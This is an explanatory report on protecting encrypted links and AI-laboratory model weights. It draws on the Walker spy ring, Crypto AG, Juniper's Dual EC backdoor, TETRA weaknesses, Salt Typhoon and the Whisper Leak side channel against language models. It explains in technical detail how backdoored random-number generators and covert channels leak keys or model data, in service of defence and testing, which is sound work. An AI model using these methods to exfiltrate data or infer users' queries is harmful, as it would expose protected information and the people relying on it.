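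With both the keys and the machines, Soviet codebreakers could decrypt radio messages they had recorded. Public estimates of how many they read rest on thin evidence. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, told American officials that the ring's material had let the Soviets decrypt more than a million messages, but he returned to Moscow a few months later. In the first official assessment, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, called the loss "very serious", according to the press report *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*. In 1986 Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, told the court sentencing Whitworth that the losses might have helped the Soviets win a war.

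The Navy's safeguards didn't catch Walker. His former wife, Barbara, telephoned the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him the following May. FBI Studies (2015) puts the KGB's payments to him at about $1 million over almost 20 years. An intelligence service would struggle to build a codebreaking programme for that price. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the affair with Britain's reading of German ciphers in the Second World War. Both gave one side access to the other's secure messages, but the Soviets bought the keys rather than using a large organisation to work them out, as the British had to.

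### Electronic keys

Paper keys are easy to photograph, so the Walker case strengthened the argument for delivering keys electronically. From the 1990s the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) let military accounts order and receive keys by computer, although many continued to use paper and tape for some equipment.

Over-the-air rekeying removes more of the need for people to handle keys. If a control station and a ship already share a transport key *T*, the station can generate a new key *K*′, encrypt it under *T* and send the result, *E*(*T*, *K*′), by radio. The ship's encryptor recovers *K*′ internally, so the crew never see it. The station can also replace a compromised key within minutes, without waiting for a courier. But a thief who holds *T* and records these transmissions can recover every new key in them.

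The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) is the successor to EKMS. The NSA runs its central computers, and custodians around the world order and distribute keys through smaller "client nodes". In 2011 a client node included a computer, a custom key processor, ten user tokens and a HAIPE encryptor, according to *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). KMI partly depends on the equipment it serves, because staff must key the encryptor before it can protect the connection that delivers other keys.

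The changeover has been slow. DOT&E reported that the Army and Navy would still need EKMS in 2018. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)* reports a further six-month delay, announced in April 2022, to KMI's third stage, which will take over higher-level key delivery from EKMS.

### The Pentagon's test results

The programme office halted KMI's first operational assessment, in 2011, after three of its planned six weeks. Testers had recorded more than 200 high-priority faults, and client nodes ran for an average of three hours between serious failures, when the target was 1,107 hours. A two-week repeat test went better. When DOT&E reported on a 2012 test at 17 locations, the main obstacle was moving accounts from the old system.

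After a test at 13 locations in early 2013, DOT&E judged KMI effective (it did its job under realistic conditions), suitable (its users could keep it running) and secure, although the tokens users need to log in were still unreliable. New features failed a test in 2018, and DOT&E found recurring staff shortages at the NSA's key operations. DOT&E reported that KMI passed the repeat test in 2019.

The newest results show the same pattern. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers a test of upgraded KMI equipment between October 2024 and January 2025. Users could order, generate and transfer keys, so DOT&E rated the system effective except for over-the-network keying, which delivers keys to equipment through a data network. That feature worked at first, but an upgrade broke its connections. DOT&E also rated the system unsuitable because of problems with support, training and maintenance.

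An earlier DOT&E report warned that KMI's test system wasn't configured like the live one, so testing could miss faults. The public reports don't say whether this contributed to the broken upgrade.

These tests mainly measure reliability, which affects secrecy indirectly. If network delivery fails, staff may have to carry keys by hand again or use an old key for longer. The reports contain less information about theft. Testers had not yet done the cyber assessment of the new KMI equipment when the latest annual report appeared, and the detailed results of the earlier security tests are classified.

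DOT&E reports from 2021 and 2023 found that the service issuing certificates to devices on SIPRNet and its unclassified counterpart could not withstand attackers of moderate ability. The programme office fixed all but one of the problems, but it held no further operational cyber test of the service before the NSA approved the whole certificate system for full use. The findings show that a certificate system can be a weak point even on a classified network, though not that anyone forged a certificate. These certificates also mostly identify workstations and servers rather than the encryptors on long-distance links.

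### Separate authorities for CSfC's two layers

CSfC is designed to limit this risk by giving each encrypted layer its own certificate authority. An attacker who steals the outer authority's signing key and issues a certificate to a fake outer encryptor may reach the gray zone, but the inner encryptors will still refuse the connection because they accept only certificates from the inner layer's authority. If both layers shared one authority, the attacker could use the stolen key to get through both.

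As with the encryptors themselves, the separation is weaker if the two authorities share an administrator or a software flaw.

Each authority must also give encryptors a list of certificates to reject. If the encryptors fetch this list once a day, a stolen device could remain trusted for up to a day after its owner reports the loss. If an encryptor loses contact with the authority, it can either keep using the old list, which might admit a stolen device, or reject all connections, which would cut off the site.

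### Keys that outsiders can calculate

Some keys are so poorly made that an attacker can calculate them instead of stealing them. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned the public internet and collected millions of public keys. Many used RSA, a method in which the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. If two devices share one prime, anyone can find it by calculating the greatest common divisor of their products. For example, 77 is 7 × 11 and 91 is 7 × 13, so their greatest common divisor is the shared prime, 7.

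The researchers used shared primes and a related fault in digital signatures to obtain the private keys of about 64,000 servers that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and about 108,000 that used SSH, a protocol for remote administration. These were 0.5% of the TLS hosts and 1.06% of the SSH hosts they scanned. Most were routers, firewalls and similar devices. Many had generated their keys soon after they were first switched on, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data to produce good random numbers.

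The problem persisted after it was publicized. Hastings, Fried and Heninger (2016), in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, examined 81 million RSA keys from six years of scans and broke more than 313,000. Many manufacturers appeared never to have issued a fix, and few owners of affected devices had installed one. In 2019, Kilgallin and Vasko of the certificate-software company Keyfactor broke about one in 172 of the certificates they gathered from the internet, but only five in 100 million in a sample from the public logs of website certificates. The weakness was therefore concentrated in devices rather than well-run websites.

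None of these surveys could measure classified encryptors, and the NSA's approval process should catch such a basic error. An AI laboratory that buys commercial equipment can also check for it. With 1,000 encryptors using RSA, there are 499,500 pairs of public keys, which an ordinary computer can check for shared primes in minutes. This check won't detect a predictable generator if it gives every device different primes.

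The other well-known study concerns the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both encryptors use the same public prime *p*. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, pointed out that many systems used the same few primes. The slowest part of the best attack known depends only on *p*, so an attacker who has finished it can break each further exchange that uses that prime with much less computation.

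The researchers demonstrated this on 512-bit primes. After about a week of preparation for one prime, they could break an individual exchange in roughly a minute. Their web attack, Logjam, tricked servers into using primes this small. They estimated that a state could plausibly do the preparation for a 1,024-bit prime. Two of them estimated that a machine able to break one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars. Breaking the most popular one would have exposed connections to 66% of the VPN servers they measured. That figure counts servers that answered an unsolicited probe, so it doesn't measure how much real traffic used the prime.

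Standards have since moved to longer primes. In 2017 the IETF advised against the 1,024-bit prime for IPsec and required support for a 2,048-bit one. In 2019 a team including Heninger completed the calculation for a 795-bit prime, using about 3,100 years of processor time. The NSA has for years required at least 3,072 bits for classified systems that use this method, well beyond the reach of the attack that Adrian and colleagues described. Old settings can remain on commercial equipment, though, so an administrator should disable them instead of relying on the two encryptors to select the stronger option. Quantum computers would threaten the longer primes too.

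### Short-lived keys and hardware storage

Modern encryption can limit what a spy like Walker gains from each theft. His key lists let the Soviets decrypt all the traffic sent under them, including messages they had already recorded. Modern encryptors can run a new Diffie–Hellman exchange for each session and erase the temporary secrets afterwards. A thief who later steals a device's long-term private key can pose as that device but can't use the key to decrypt old sessions. This property is called forward secrecy. HAIPE's pre-placed keys don't provide it if they encrypt the traffic directly.

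On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, a key used for one hour may protect up to 4.5 terabytes, more than twice the size of the 2-terabyte model in the previous section's example. A laboratory could instead change keys after every 50 gigabytes, so that a thief would need 40 keys to decrypt the whole model. This limits what someone can decrypt with a single stolen key, but it does little against malicious software inside the encryptor, which can copy each new key as it appears.

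Hardware storage keeps the private key inside the security module at all times. An intruder who takes over the surrounding computer may still be able to request signatures, but only until the defenders remove the intruder or disconnect the module. Walker's photographs, by contrast, stayed useful for as long as the keys he had copied.

### Couriers and administrators

An air gap removes the need for keys to protect long-distance links, but it also relies on trusted people. Administrators can read or copy data inside the isolated network, and couriers carry drives across the gap. If the drives are encrypted, someone has to manage the keys for them too.

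Walker's ring also stole readable documents, which no encryptor could have prevented. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks to Prove Whitworth Knew Soviets Got Data* (1986) reports Walker's testimony that Whitworth took a year's worth of secret messages from the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*. Isolating the network would not have stopped a trusted communications specialist from carrying papers or film off the ship either.

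A small theft can yield more from an encrypted network than from an isolated site. A 32-byte key is about 60 billion times smaller than a 2-terabyte model, yet it can decrypt any traffic sent under it. A thief at an isolated site has to remove the model itself. Under RAND's 1% limit on the capacity of outgoing devices, that would take at least 100 trips for a full copy, or ten for a tenth of the model. A stolen key is useless without access to the encrypted traffic, but a major intelligence service may well have that access already.

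Both approaches benefit from a rule that no one works alone. If opening a key safe had required two people, Walker would have needed an accomplice or a careless colleague. The same applies to an administrator in a Weight Enclave. An air gap can reduce what one dishonest person can take, but the organisation still needs just as many trustworthy people.

### Evidence that would settle the question

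The NSA could publish yearly counts of lost, copied or late-destroyed keys, along with the number of accounts and how long each incident took to discover. These figures would show whether electronic delivery has reduced mistakes. They would understate theft, because Walker's thefts would not have appeared in them for 17 years.

The pending cyber assessment of KMI could provide better evidence if DOT&E released a summary of the results. Testers should start with one custodian's token and password, then try to obtain keys belonging to other accounts. They should also keep an encryptor as if they had stolen it and measure how long the rest of the network continues to trust it.

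To compare encryption with isolation directly, an organisation could ask a key custodian at a connected site and an administrator at an isolated one to act as spies for a month. It would give the custodian's partners recorded traffic from the encrypted line and let the administrator try to smuggle data out by hand. It would then measure how much protected data each team obtained and how soon anyone noticed.

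## Can the encryption equipment be trusted?

A well-guarded key gives little protection if the encryptor that uses it is weak. The manufacturer may have weakened the device on purpose, an intruder may have altered it before it shipped, or an attacker may have found an ordinary programming mistake. Buyers need to consider these failures separately because different people can fix them. A manufacturer's engineers will usually repair a mistake and may spot an intruder's change, but they won't help against a weakness their employer ordered.

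### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG was one of the world's leading sellers of cipher machines. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly run it. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the two agencies signed their agreement in 1970. Dark Reading's *CIA's Secret Ownership of Crypto AG Enabled Extensive Espionage* quotes a CIA report that called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century".

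About 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, bought the company's devices between the Second World War and the start of this century, according to Daily Sabah (2020). Dark Reading also lists Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the Vatican.

The machines did encrypt, and their output looked random. The two agencies needed a flaw that customers wouldn't notice but that would let the agencies' own computers break the code. The Post reported that the NSA designed the inner workings of one electronic model from the 1960s, and that its secret stream seemed endless but repeated at short intervals. Each repeat let an analyst cancel the stream out, as when a modern encryptor uses the same *N* twice. The company also made secure versions for some friendly governments, so testing one customer's machine would have revealed little about another's.

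The operation outlasted the Cold War. The BND left in the early 1990s, but according to MyNorthwest's *CIA read secrets of spies and foreign governments for years, report reveals*, the CIA carried on until the United States suspended the operation in 2018, 48 years after the Munich agreement.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed much of the story from separate records. According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, and had benefited from sharing information with them. The Swiss government learned of this only in late 2019. Swissinfo quotes the inquiry as saying the long concealment also revealed shortcomings in the government's supervision. The inquiry drew heavily on old operational files but warned in its report, published that November (Swiss Parliament, 2020), that other important documents might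 not have survived. The evidence for secret ownership is therefore strong, but the public record of which machines were readable, and when, is less complete.

Many customers presumably chose a Swiss supplier because Switzerland was neutral, but they could not tell from the seller's nationality who owned the company or designed its machines.

### Dual EC and Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen devices, which combined a firewall with a VPN encryptor. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that an intruder could read VPN traffic after changing one constant (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016).

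The constant was part of a random-number generator. Encryptors need many random numbers for their keys, but true randomness is slow to collect, so most devices collect a small amount and use a formula to produce many more numbers from it. The generator stores a secret number, called the state, and calculates each output from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

The NSA designed one such generator, Dual EC, and NIST adopted it as a standard. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a particular equation. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result. Dual EC has two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*. From the current state *s*, it calculates

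output *r* = *x*(*sQ*) and next state *s*′ = *x*(*sP*),

where *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point. It releases 30 of the 32 bytes of *r*.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The two missing bytes leave 65,536 possible values of *r*, and a computer can try them all quickly. For the correct one, the eavesdropper rebuilds the point *sQ* and multiplies it by *d*:

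*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so the eavesdropper can now run the generator forward.

Calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* alone would mean breaking elliptic-curve encryption in general. But whoever chooses *Q* can pick a secret number *e*, publish *Q* = *eP*, and easily calculate *d* as the inverse of *e*. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this danger in 2007, a year before Juniper adopted Dual EC.

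### How the raw output reached the line

After leaked NSA documents renewed these suspicions in 2013, Juniper said its products had two safeguards. They used a *Q* that Juniper had generated itself, and they passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. The second safeguard would have blocked the attack, which needs raw Dual EC output.

However, X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) traced this to a counter that two parts of the program shared. One part loaded fresh Dual EC output into X9.31 and set the counter to 32. The next part was supposed to run X9.31 until the counter passed 31, but the counter already had, so the program skipped X9.31 and returned the raw Dual EC output, which was still in memory.

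Some of that output went over the line unencrypted. When two encryptors agree on a key, each sends the other a nonce, a random number that makes the exchange unique. ScreenOS used to send 20-byte nonces, too short for the attack, which needs about 26 bytes from one point. The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC lengthened them to 32 bytes. It also began preparing nonces in advance, so the generator usually produced a connection's nonce before its secret Diffie–Hellman number.

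An eavesdropper who knew *d* could therefore take the nonce from the line, calculate the state and predict that secret number, which is normally enough to work out the traffic keys. Forward secrecy doesn't help, because the eavesdropper can recalculate the temporary secrets even after both devices have erased them.

The researchers tested the attack on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, made connections in three configurations, and decrypted each connection using only its own recorded packets. Some configurations using the older version of the key-exchange protocol would have resisted the attack, because the traffic keys also depended on a strong secret that administrators had loaded into both devices beforehand. Predicting the random numbers wasn't enough to work out those keys. In the newer version, the secret only proved each device's identity,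 so it didn't protect the traffic from this attack.

At some point before two releases in August and September 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Until then, only someone who knew *d* for Juniper's *Q*, if anyone did, could have decrypted the traffic this way. Afterwards, whoever knew *d* for the new *Q* could do so. The output looked as random as before, so customers could not have detected the change by examining it. The intruder also changed the expected result in the device's test of its own generator.

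### Who was responsible

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. It says the intruders stole the ScreenOS source code in 2012, then returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed that break-in and another in 2014, but took them for attempts to steal trade secrets. Juniper has publicly blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

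Bloomberg also reports, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, that Juniper used Dual EC because the Pentagon required it for some future contracts, even though NIST had approved three alternatives that were free of such suspicions.

The intruders may have had access for longer than Juniper's investigation concluded. Bloomberg dates a second hidden entrance, a master password, to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in software that Juniper released in April 2013, which is better evidence than the memories of Bloomberg's sources. No one has publicly shown that the intruders decrypted any customer's traffic. Juniper told customers in 2015 that it had received no reports of such attacks (Fortune, 2015), but passive decryption would have left no trace for customers to find.

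No one has shown that the NSA knew *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, either. Juniper has never explained how it generated that constant. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, and later said it couldn't find the report.

The affair weakens the argument that the NSA would not leave a flaw in equipment its own side uses. The Pentagon was a major NetScreen customer. If the NSA did plant a weakness in Dual EC, it probably relied on nobody else being able to calculate *d*. The intruders didn't have to calculate it, because they could choose a new *Q*.

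### Ordinary flaws in VPN appliances

An attacker who finds a programming mistake doesn't need the manufacturer's help or access to its code. According to a leaked 2011 document that Bloomberg describes, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had secret ways to exploit at least 13 NetScreen models. It didn't need Dual EC for this.

The problem has continued. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian government agencies to check their Cisco firewalls within days. Attackers were using previously unknown flaws to take control of the devices and, in some cases, had altered the permanent memory so that they kept access even after the owner restarted or upgraded the device. In February 2026 CISA told the same agencies to find and replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that their manufacturers no longer supported.

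Attackers also target routers. The Record reported on a group that compromised Juniper routers for espionage. The security company Mandiant said the intruders valued stealth and long-term access, and were moving from devices at the edge of networks to the routers inside internet providers. Encryption protects a customer's packets from such intruders only while the encryptors themselves are secure.

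In October 2025 the American company F5 disclosed that state hackers had spent a long time inside its systems. They took details of some flaws and parts of the source code for BIG-IP, its widely used family of network products. Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) attributes the breach to China, citing people familiar with the matter. F5 said it had found no sign that the hackers altered its code. But they may have learned about flaws before customers could fix them, so a customer has reason to worry about a break-in at its supplier even if the product it receives is genuine.

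### Police and military radios

TETRA is a European radio standard that police, armed forces and infrastructure operators use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 but kept its encryption algorithms secret. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, is the first detailed public analysis of TETRA. The three work for the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, which extracted the algorithms from a radio and announced five vulnerabilities in July 2023.

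The clearest case of deliberate weakening was TEA1, an algorithm for commercial users and restricted exports. It takes an 80-bit key, but one step in the calculation reduces this to 32 bits. An attacker therefore has to try at most 2³² keys (about 4.3 billion) instead of 2⁸⁰ (about a trillion trillion). Midnight Blue recovered a TEA1 key on a consumer laptop from 1998.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed the reason in the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that a full-strength version wouldn't have been exportable and that some government authorities had helped with the design, but he rejected the word "backdoor". ETSI said that the manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised customers, but the algorithm's details were confidential, so buyers had no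 public way to find out. Whether or not the weakness counts as a backdoor, TEA1's users were in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers.

Midnight Blue found no hard evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but said eavesdropping through TEA1 would be impossible to detect. ETSI advised anyone who needed more protection to add end-to-end encryption, which encrypts a call from one radio to the other. Murgatroyd said British users always did this.

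In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported problems with that extra layer too. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that the researchers examined a popular end-to-end product made by Sepura. One of its options used AES but reduced the key's strength from 128 to 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

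A 56-bit layer on top of TEA1 gives barely more than 56 bits of protection, not 88, if an attacker can tell when the TEA1 key is correct, for example from the predictable format of radio messages. The attacker can then search for the two keys one after the other, which takes 2³² + 2⁵⁶ guesses, almost the same as for the 56-bit layer alone.

The researchers also found that networks supporting several TETRA algorithms used one network key for all of them. An attacker could recover the key through TEA1 and then use it against traffic protected by a stronger algorithm. CSfC avoids this mistake by giving each layer its own key.

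According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), ETSI replied that the end-to-end mechanism was not part of its standard and that buyers could choose another. The article says nobody had evidence of attacks using the new flaws, most of which had no patch. Midnight Blue recommended moving to a better end-to-end product.

### Which remedies would have worked

Customers and manufacturers could have tried several safeguards. The table compares them for three deliberate changes and for ordinary flaws.

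| Remedy | Crypto AG | Juniper's changed *Q* | TEA1 | Ordinary flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government design | Yes, if by the buyer's own government | No | Yes, if by the buyer's own government | Some |
| Published algorithms | Probably | No | Yes | Few |
| Source review | Yes, if independent | Yes, but late | Yes, if reviewers could publish | Some |
| Reproducible builds | No | Possibly | No | No |
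| Two suppliers in series | Yes, if the other was honest | Yes | Yes, if the other layer was strong | Most |

Government experts contributed to the weaknesses in two of these products and designed the generator behind the third. A government has more incentive to make Type 1 encryptors secure, because they guard its own secrets. That incentive doesn't extend to equipment that goes to a foreign customer whose messages the government would like to read.

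Publishing TEA1 would almost certainly have exposed the shortened key, because anyone with some training could have followed the calculation. ETSI (2023) accepted the general argument for publication and decided to publish all the algorithms for TETRA's radio link, including three newer ones. But publication only helps if buyers act on what researchers find. Dual EC was public, and Juniper's engineers adopted it knowing about the suspected backdoor.

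Public documents can also go unexamined for years. Midnight Blue reported that TETRA's protocol lacked message authentication, although ETSI had always published that protocol.

Reviewing the source code can catch changes that don't appear in the published algorithm. Juniper's review found the altered *Q*, though more than three years after the first affected release. But several experienced researchers missed the shared counter, even when they suspected a bug in that routine. A testing laboratory had also checked ScreenOS against an earlier version of FIPS 140-3, the standard the draft SL5 rules rely on, without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

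Secret review can also leave customers unaware of weaknesses. Radio manufacturers could read TEA1 under a confidentiality agreement, but their customers still didn't learn about the shorter key.

A reproducible build lets someone else compile the source code and get the same file as the manufacturer, bit for bit. A mismatch suggests that somebody altered the product after the engineers finished the code. If the intruders changed ScreenOS only on the release server, as Bloomberg's account suggests, a customer who built it from the original source would have found a different file. If they also changed the main copy of the source code, the two files would have matched. Reproducible builds would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, because their machines worked as the designers intended.

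Putting another company's encryptor behind a NetScreen device would have protected the contents of the traffic even after the intruders changed *Q*. A second supplier is the most useful protection against unknown faults, as long as the two layers don't fail for the same reasons. TETRA's two weak layers came from different bodies, yet an attacker could break both. Adding a second encryptor to a Crypto AG machine would also have helped little if the CIA or a partner agency had weakened that one too.

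### Other states' certificates and isolated clusters

A laboratory that relies on another country's certification has the same problem as Crypto AG's customers. The certifying agency knows more about the equipment than the buyer does, and may want to read the buyer's traffic. A European or Indian laboratory can't rule this out from an American certificate, and an American laboratory would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. Even a laboratory that trusts its own government needs to ask whether officials put a weakness in a commercial standard to use against foreigners.

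Buying the two encryptors from countries that don't share intelligence would reduce this risk, because neither government could read the traffic without the other's secret. An American and a German supplier would have been a poor choice during the Crypto AG operation, which the two countries' intelligence services ran together. Procurement rules may prevent a laboratory from buying from a rival country, so it may have to build one layer itself from public algorithms and open-source software. That requires skilled staff, who could still make worse mistakes than a supplier would.

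Isolated clusters depend on suppliers too. Removing outside links makes a weakness like Dual EC much less useful, because an eavesdropper must record traffic to exploit it. But a laboratory still has to buy chips, switches, management software and data diodes. A malicious component could damage a training run or hide information in results that staff approve for release. The encrypted drives that couriers carry also need unpredictable keys, so a bad random number generator would weaken them just as it would weaken a network encryptor.

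### Tests a laboratory could run

A private laboratory can't determine whether an intelligence agency has secretly weakened a product, but it can find out how much its own checks would catch. Before buying, it should ask each supplier for the source code, permission to publish any flaws after a reasonable delay, and the means to reproduce the finished software. If a supplier refuses, the laboratory will know which claims it has to accept on trust, though a refusal doesn't prove dishonesty.

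The laboratory could then load a known starting value into a test device and compare its keys and nonces with those a separate program produces from the same value. This would have exposed both problems in ScreenOS, because the skipped generator and the changed *Q* would each have produced the wrong output. The expected outputs have to come from outside the product, since Juniper's intruder changed the expected output stored inside it. The supplier would need to provide a test mode, and the laboratory would have to confirm that normal operation uses the same code.

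A tougher trial would test the reviewers. A separate team would plant harmless changes in copies of the software, such as an altered constant, a shared counter or a shortened key. Some changes would go into the source code and others only into the finished file. The laboratory would record how many the reviewers found and how long they took. If they missed a changed constant, the laboratory could not rely on source review to protect against an intruder like the one at Juniper.

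Chips are harder to check. Specialists can cut open a sample and compare its circuits with the design, but this destroys the sample and provides little evidence about chips from other batches. The laboratory could instead test what an attacker could do with a compromised encryptor, using the kind of attack trial suggested earlier for CSfC. It would run the trial from each encryptor in turn, because either supplier might be dishonest.

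## What can an observer learn from encrypted traffic?

An observer of an encrypted link can still see that two sites are communicating, how much they send and when. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from these signs without reading the messages. The observer only has to record packets as they pass, with no need for a key or a flaw in the encryptor, and the link's owners usually can't detect the recording.

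### What the black side shows

An observer on the carrier's line can read a few parts of each encrypted packet. The outer addresses identify the two sites but not the computers behind them. The observer can also capture two packets an hour apart and subtract their sequence numbers to find how many packets passed in between.

Packet sizes are nearly as easy to work out. Encryption adds a predictable number of bytes, so an observer who sees the 1,456-byte packet from the earlier IPsec example can calculate the original's length to within a few bytes. Timing helps identify the activity. A phone call sends small packets at regular intervals, a file transfer sends a run of full-sized ones, and an idle link sends almost nothing.

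Some encryptors copy a six-bit priority marking to the outer header. If phone calls have one marking and email another, an observer can count each separately. IPsec also has rules for copying a bit that prevents routers from splitting the packet and two bits that indicate congestion.

### Leaking data through a copied field

Suppose malicious software has infected a server at a Secret site. Every packet goes to another Secret site, and the attackers can't read the encrypted contents. The software can still leak data if the encryptor copies each packet's priority field to the unencrypted outer header. It can set the field to any of 64 values, so an accomplice on the carrier's line can read six bits from each packet.

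At six bits per packet, leaking a 256-bit key would take 43 packets. At a million packets per second, the channel would carry 6 megabits per second, enough to leak a 2-terabyte model in about 31 days. Other traffic on the link would slow this down. Checking the authentication tag would not detect the leak, because the packets are genuine. With two commercial encryption layers, the leak would work only if both encryptors copied the field.

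An administrator can limit the field to four values, which cuts the leak to two bits per packet. Leaking the model would then take 93 days, but leaking a key would still take only 128 packets. Writing the same value on every packet closes the channel, though phone calls lose their priority on a crowded line.

The congestion bits can carry a signal in either direction, because routers are allowed to change them on the way. In *RFC 9347*, an internet standard for hiding traffic patterns, Hopps warns that IPsec doesn't protect these bits and advises against enabling them by default. Even if no fields are copied, malicious software can send a large packet for a 1 and a small packet for a 0. Stopping that requires controlling the size and timing of every packet that leaves.

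### Salt Typhoon and the observer's position

An observer needs access to a network that carries the traffic, and hackers backed by the Chinese government have broken into telephone and internet carriers. Security companies call one such group Salt Typhoon. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), a joint advisory with agencies from 12 other countries, covers hacking that partly overlaps with the group's. It reports that the hackers had been operating since at least 2021 and focused on carriers' large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers to their customers.

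Once inside a router, the attackers used its own diagnostic functions to record packets from particular customers or to send copies of passing traffic elsewhere. They sometimes rerouted traffic through equipment they controlled. They had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use previously unknown ones. CISA (2025) says the advisory draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, which makes it good evidence for these methods.

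ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites the FBI as saying that Salt Typhoon had hit organisations in more than 80 countries. It also says the hackers stayed inside state National Guard networks for almost a year. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (August 2026) names Viasat, Charter and Windstream among the victims, alongside AT&T and Verizon. T-Mobile found its intruders early, after months of searching.

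CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* describes a 2022 report warning that attackers could readily compromise American telephone networks from anywhere in the world. CISA commissioned the report, which was released in November 2026 through a lawsuit.

A state can also watch traffic from equipment it owns. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the committee counted 143 active network assets belonging to China Mobile's American subsidiary. The committee also found China Mobile's network at least 192 times in routes to servers linked to Salt Typhoon, but it called that routing evidence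 inconclusive and didn't accuse the company's American staff of taking part. The finding about equipment is firmer because the committee used subpoenaed company records and eight interviews under oath (Defense One, 2026).

These accounts show that a hostile state can reach a position from which it could analyse the pattern of traffic between military or laboratory encryptors, though none describes anyone doing so. The hackers also stole a large collection of call records, which show who called whom and when, so they evidently considered such information worth having.

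### Websites and speech

Researchers have shown that encrypted tunnels leak information about what people are doing. A web page is a collection of files of particular sizes, so loading it produces a characteristic set of packets. In 2009 Dominik Herrmann, Rolf Wendolsky and Hannes Federrath recorded more than 300,000 visits to 775 websites through several privacy tools, including an IPsec tunnel and other VPNs. Their program identified the correct site about 95% of the time or more for the VPNs, but only about 3% of the time for Tor, which sends traffic in uniform-sized pieces through several relays. In 2016 Gerard Draper-Gil and colleagues used timing alone to recognise broad categories of use inside a VPN, such as streaming, chat and file transfer, with more than 80% accuracy.

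Encrypted internet phone calls can reveal some of what is said because some systems use fewer bits for simple sounds than for complex ones. Encryption preserves packet lengths, so the sequence of packet sizes follows the sounds of the words. Charles Wright and colleagues tested this in 2008 with standard recordings of many speakers. Without any recording of the speaker's voice to learn from, their program found chosen phrases in encrypted calls with an average accuracy of about 50%, and above 90% for some phrases.

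In 2011 Andrew White and colleagues tried to produce transcripts without choosing phrases beforehand. They divided the packets into likely speech sounds and assembled these into words. Most of the transcripts were poor, though a few came close to the original sentence. A network operator can largely prevent both attacks by using a speech format that sends the same number of bits for every sound.

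### Whisper Leak

Language models leak information in a similar way when they send an answer a few words at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could use this to recognise the topic of a question. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, sending up to 21,716 queries to each of 28 commercial models. They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart using the sizes and timing of the encrypted data.

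Each attack's score combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of target conversations it found, and a perfect score is 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were 82 to 84% for Google's Gemini models, which sent more text at once, and the lowest was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

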